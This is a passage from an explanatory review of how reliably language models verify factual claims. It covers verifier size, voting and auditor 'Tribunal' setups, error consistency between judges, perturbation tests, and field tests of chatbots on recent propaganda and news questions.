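Whether the larger model is worse also depends on how wrong decisions are weighed against undecided claims. The 27B model gave 28 wrong decisions and 151 answers of Not Enough Information, whereas the 9B model gave 50 and 93. If a person has to check every claim the model leaves undecided, the 27B model is the better choice when avoiding one wrong decision is worth more than about 2.6 extra checks.

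The setup may also have favoured the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt on the 9B model, turned off extended reasoning and used compressed versions of all the models. They note that a question-answering study found the opposite: large models answered despite insufficient evidence, while small ones abstained. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that size generally makes verifiers more cautious.

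The five votes provide the clearest evidence that an irrelevant feature affected the verdicts. They differed only in the order of the passages, but the 9B model gave the same verdict all five times on only 200 of the 300 claims. Majority voting hid most of this variation, and the vote and the single judge differed in correctness on 8% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues did not repeat the vote with the 27B model, so it is unclear whether the effect shrinks with model size.

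### Adding roles

The Tribunal alone did worse than a single 9B judge, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had got right. Replacing the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's only on claims the Tribunal decided raised the 9B judge's total from 186 to 195, one fewer than the five votes achieved at a similar cost. The same replacement raised the 27B judge's total from 156 to between 176 and 186, depending on which models filled the roles. In every version, the Tribunal also overturned six to eight correct verdicts.

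The Tribunal's outcomes depended most on the choice of auditor, so it was in effect a second judge with the auditor's tendencies. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. The figure was 72% to 75% when the proposers were the same but the auditors were Qwen models of different sizes.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

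κ = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *c* is the share of claims on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The 27B Qwen and 31B Gemma judges were each right on about 53% of the claims, which makes *e* about 50%. Their κ was 0.78, so *c* was about 89%. They were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen judges of different sizes had a κ of only 0.52. So using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. But the shared errors may not come from a shared shortcut, because 113 of the 27B Qwen judge's errors were answers of Not Enough Information, and the Gemma judge seems to have been similarly cautious.

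One error looks like the old reliance on word overlap. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the passages written for it had been left out. The remaining passages included an answer about an unrelated story, which traced a statement to a prank website called React 365. Only the number connected this passage to the claim, but both 9B proposers quoted it as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned Refuted. With a 27B auditor, the Tribunal abstained.

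### How far up the tests go

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were used in many of the perturbation tests, including FactEval's tests of spelling noise and appended phrases and the work on persuasive wording. The results suggest where a larger model might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because failure rates can change with size. On negated questions, for example, Gemma's rate of repeated answers fell by more than a third between its versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters.

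The tests with paraphrased scientific claims used models of up to 38 billion parameters. Aarnes and Setty included GPT-5.4 Pro in their tests of altered numbers, and much smaller models trained on such edits beat it. Studies have also tested commercial models from 2026 on conflicting evidence and repeated reports, and both still caused errors in some of the models.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o with spelling noise, but on general reasoning rather than fact-checking, using 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but light typing errors reduced it to 70%. A typing error in a mathematics problem can change a quantity and leave nothing to check it against, whereas a verifier can compare a misspelled name with the evidence. No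 published study seems to have tested a leading 2026 model on spelling noise, appended phrases or persuasive rewrites when the evidence was in its prompt.

### Chatbots in everyday use

Tests of commercial chatbots do cover current models, and they resemble ordinary use more closely. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot tested rejected that premise.

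On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than search engines did. A search engine failed when every relevant link on its first page gave only false information. The summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's did not, although Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. Google disputed the method, arguing that many answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. With only 30 questions, a chatbot that debunks three quarters of them could have a true rate between about 57% and 87%.

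The stories were so recent that the chatbots had probably learned little about them in training. Their success must have come mostly from searching or from judging the stories implausible. In one case, ChatGPT made sensible use of a source's identity, pointing out that figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, logged 39 major errors in five months by asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about false claims and fake content. This count does not show how common such errors are. When Full Fact repeated the questions after publishing its own fact-checks, some models still gave misinformation. Many of the errors concerned images and footage, which tests of written claims don't cover.

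Neither NPR's test nor Full Fact's isolates the effect of a perturbation. NPR's questions contained a false premise, but NPR published no results for neutral versions, so the effect of the premise is unknown. Full Fact worded its questions neutrally and had no loaded versions to compare them with. It also repeated questions after a fact-check had appeared, which comes closer to an experiment, but the models and the rest of the web may also have changed in the meantime.

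Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods. But when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave 2025, the year of the women's European title, on some days and 2022 on others. Gemini once said that 12,210 migrants had crossed to Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had taken the total through 1 August and subtracted only July's arrivals, so its figure also included arrivals on 1 August.

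Results can also depend heavily on the questions and the grading. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study in which Forum AI, a start-up, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The company graded the answers with an AI model it had built, which marked nearly 36% of those about elections as containing a factual error.

A field test could measure the effect of a false premise by asking each question in a loaded and a neutral version on the same day, several times each. With five repetitions, NPR's 30 stories would require 300 questions per chatbot. The repetitions would show how much of the difference between the two versions was ordinary variation.
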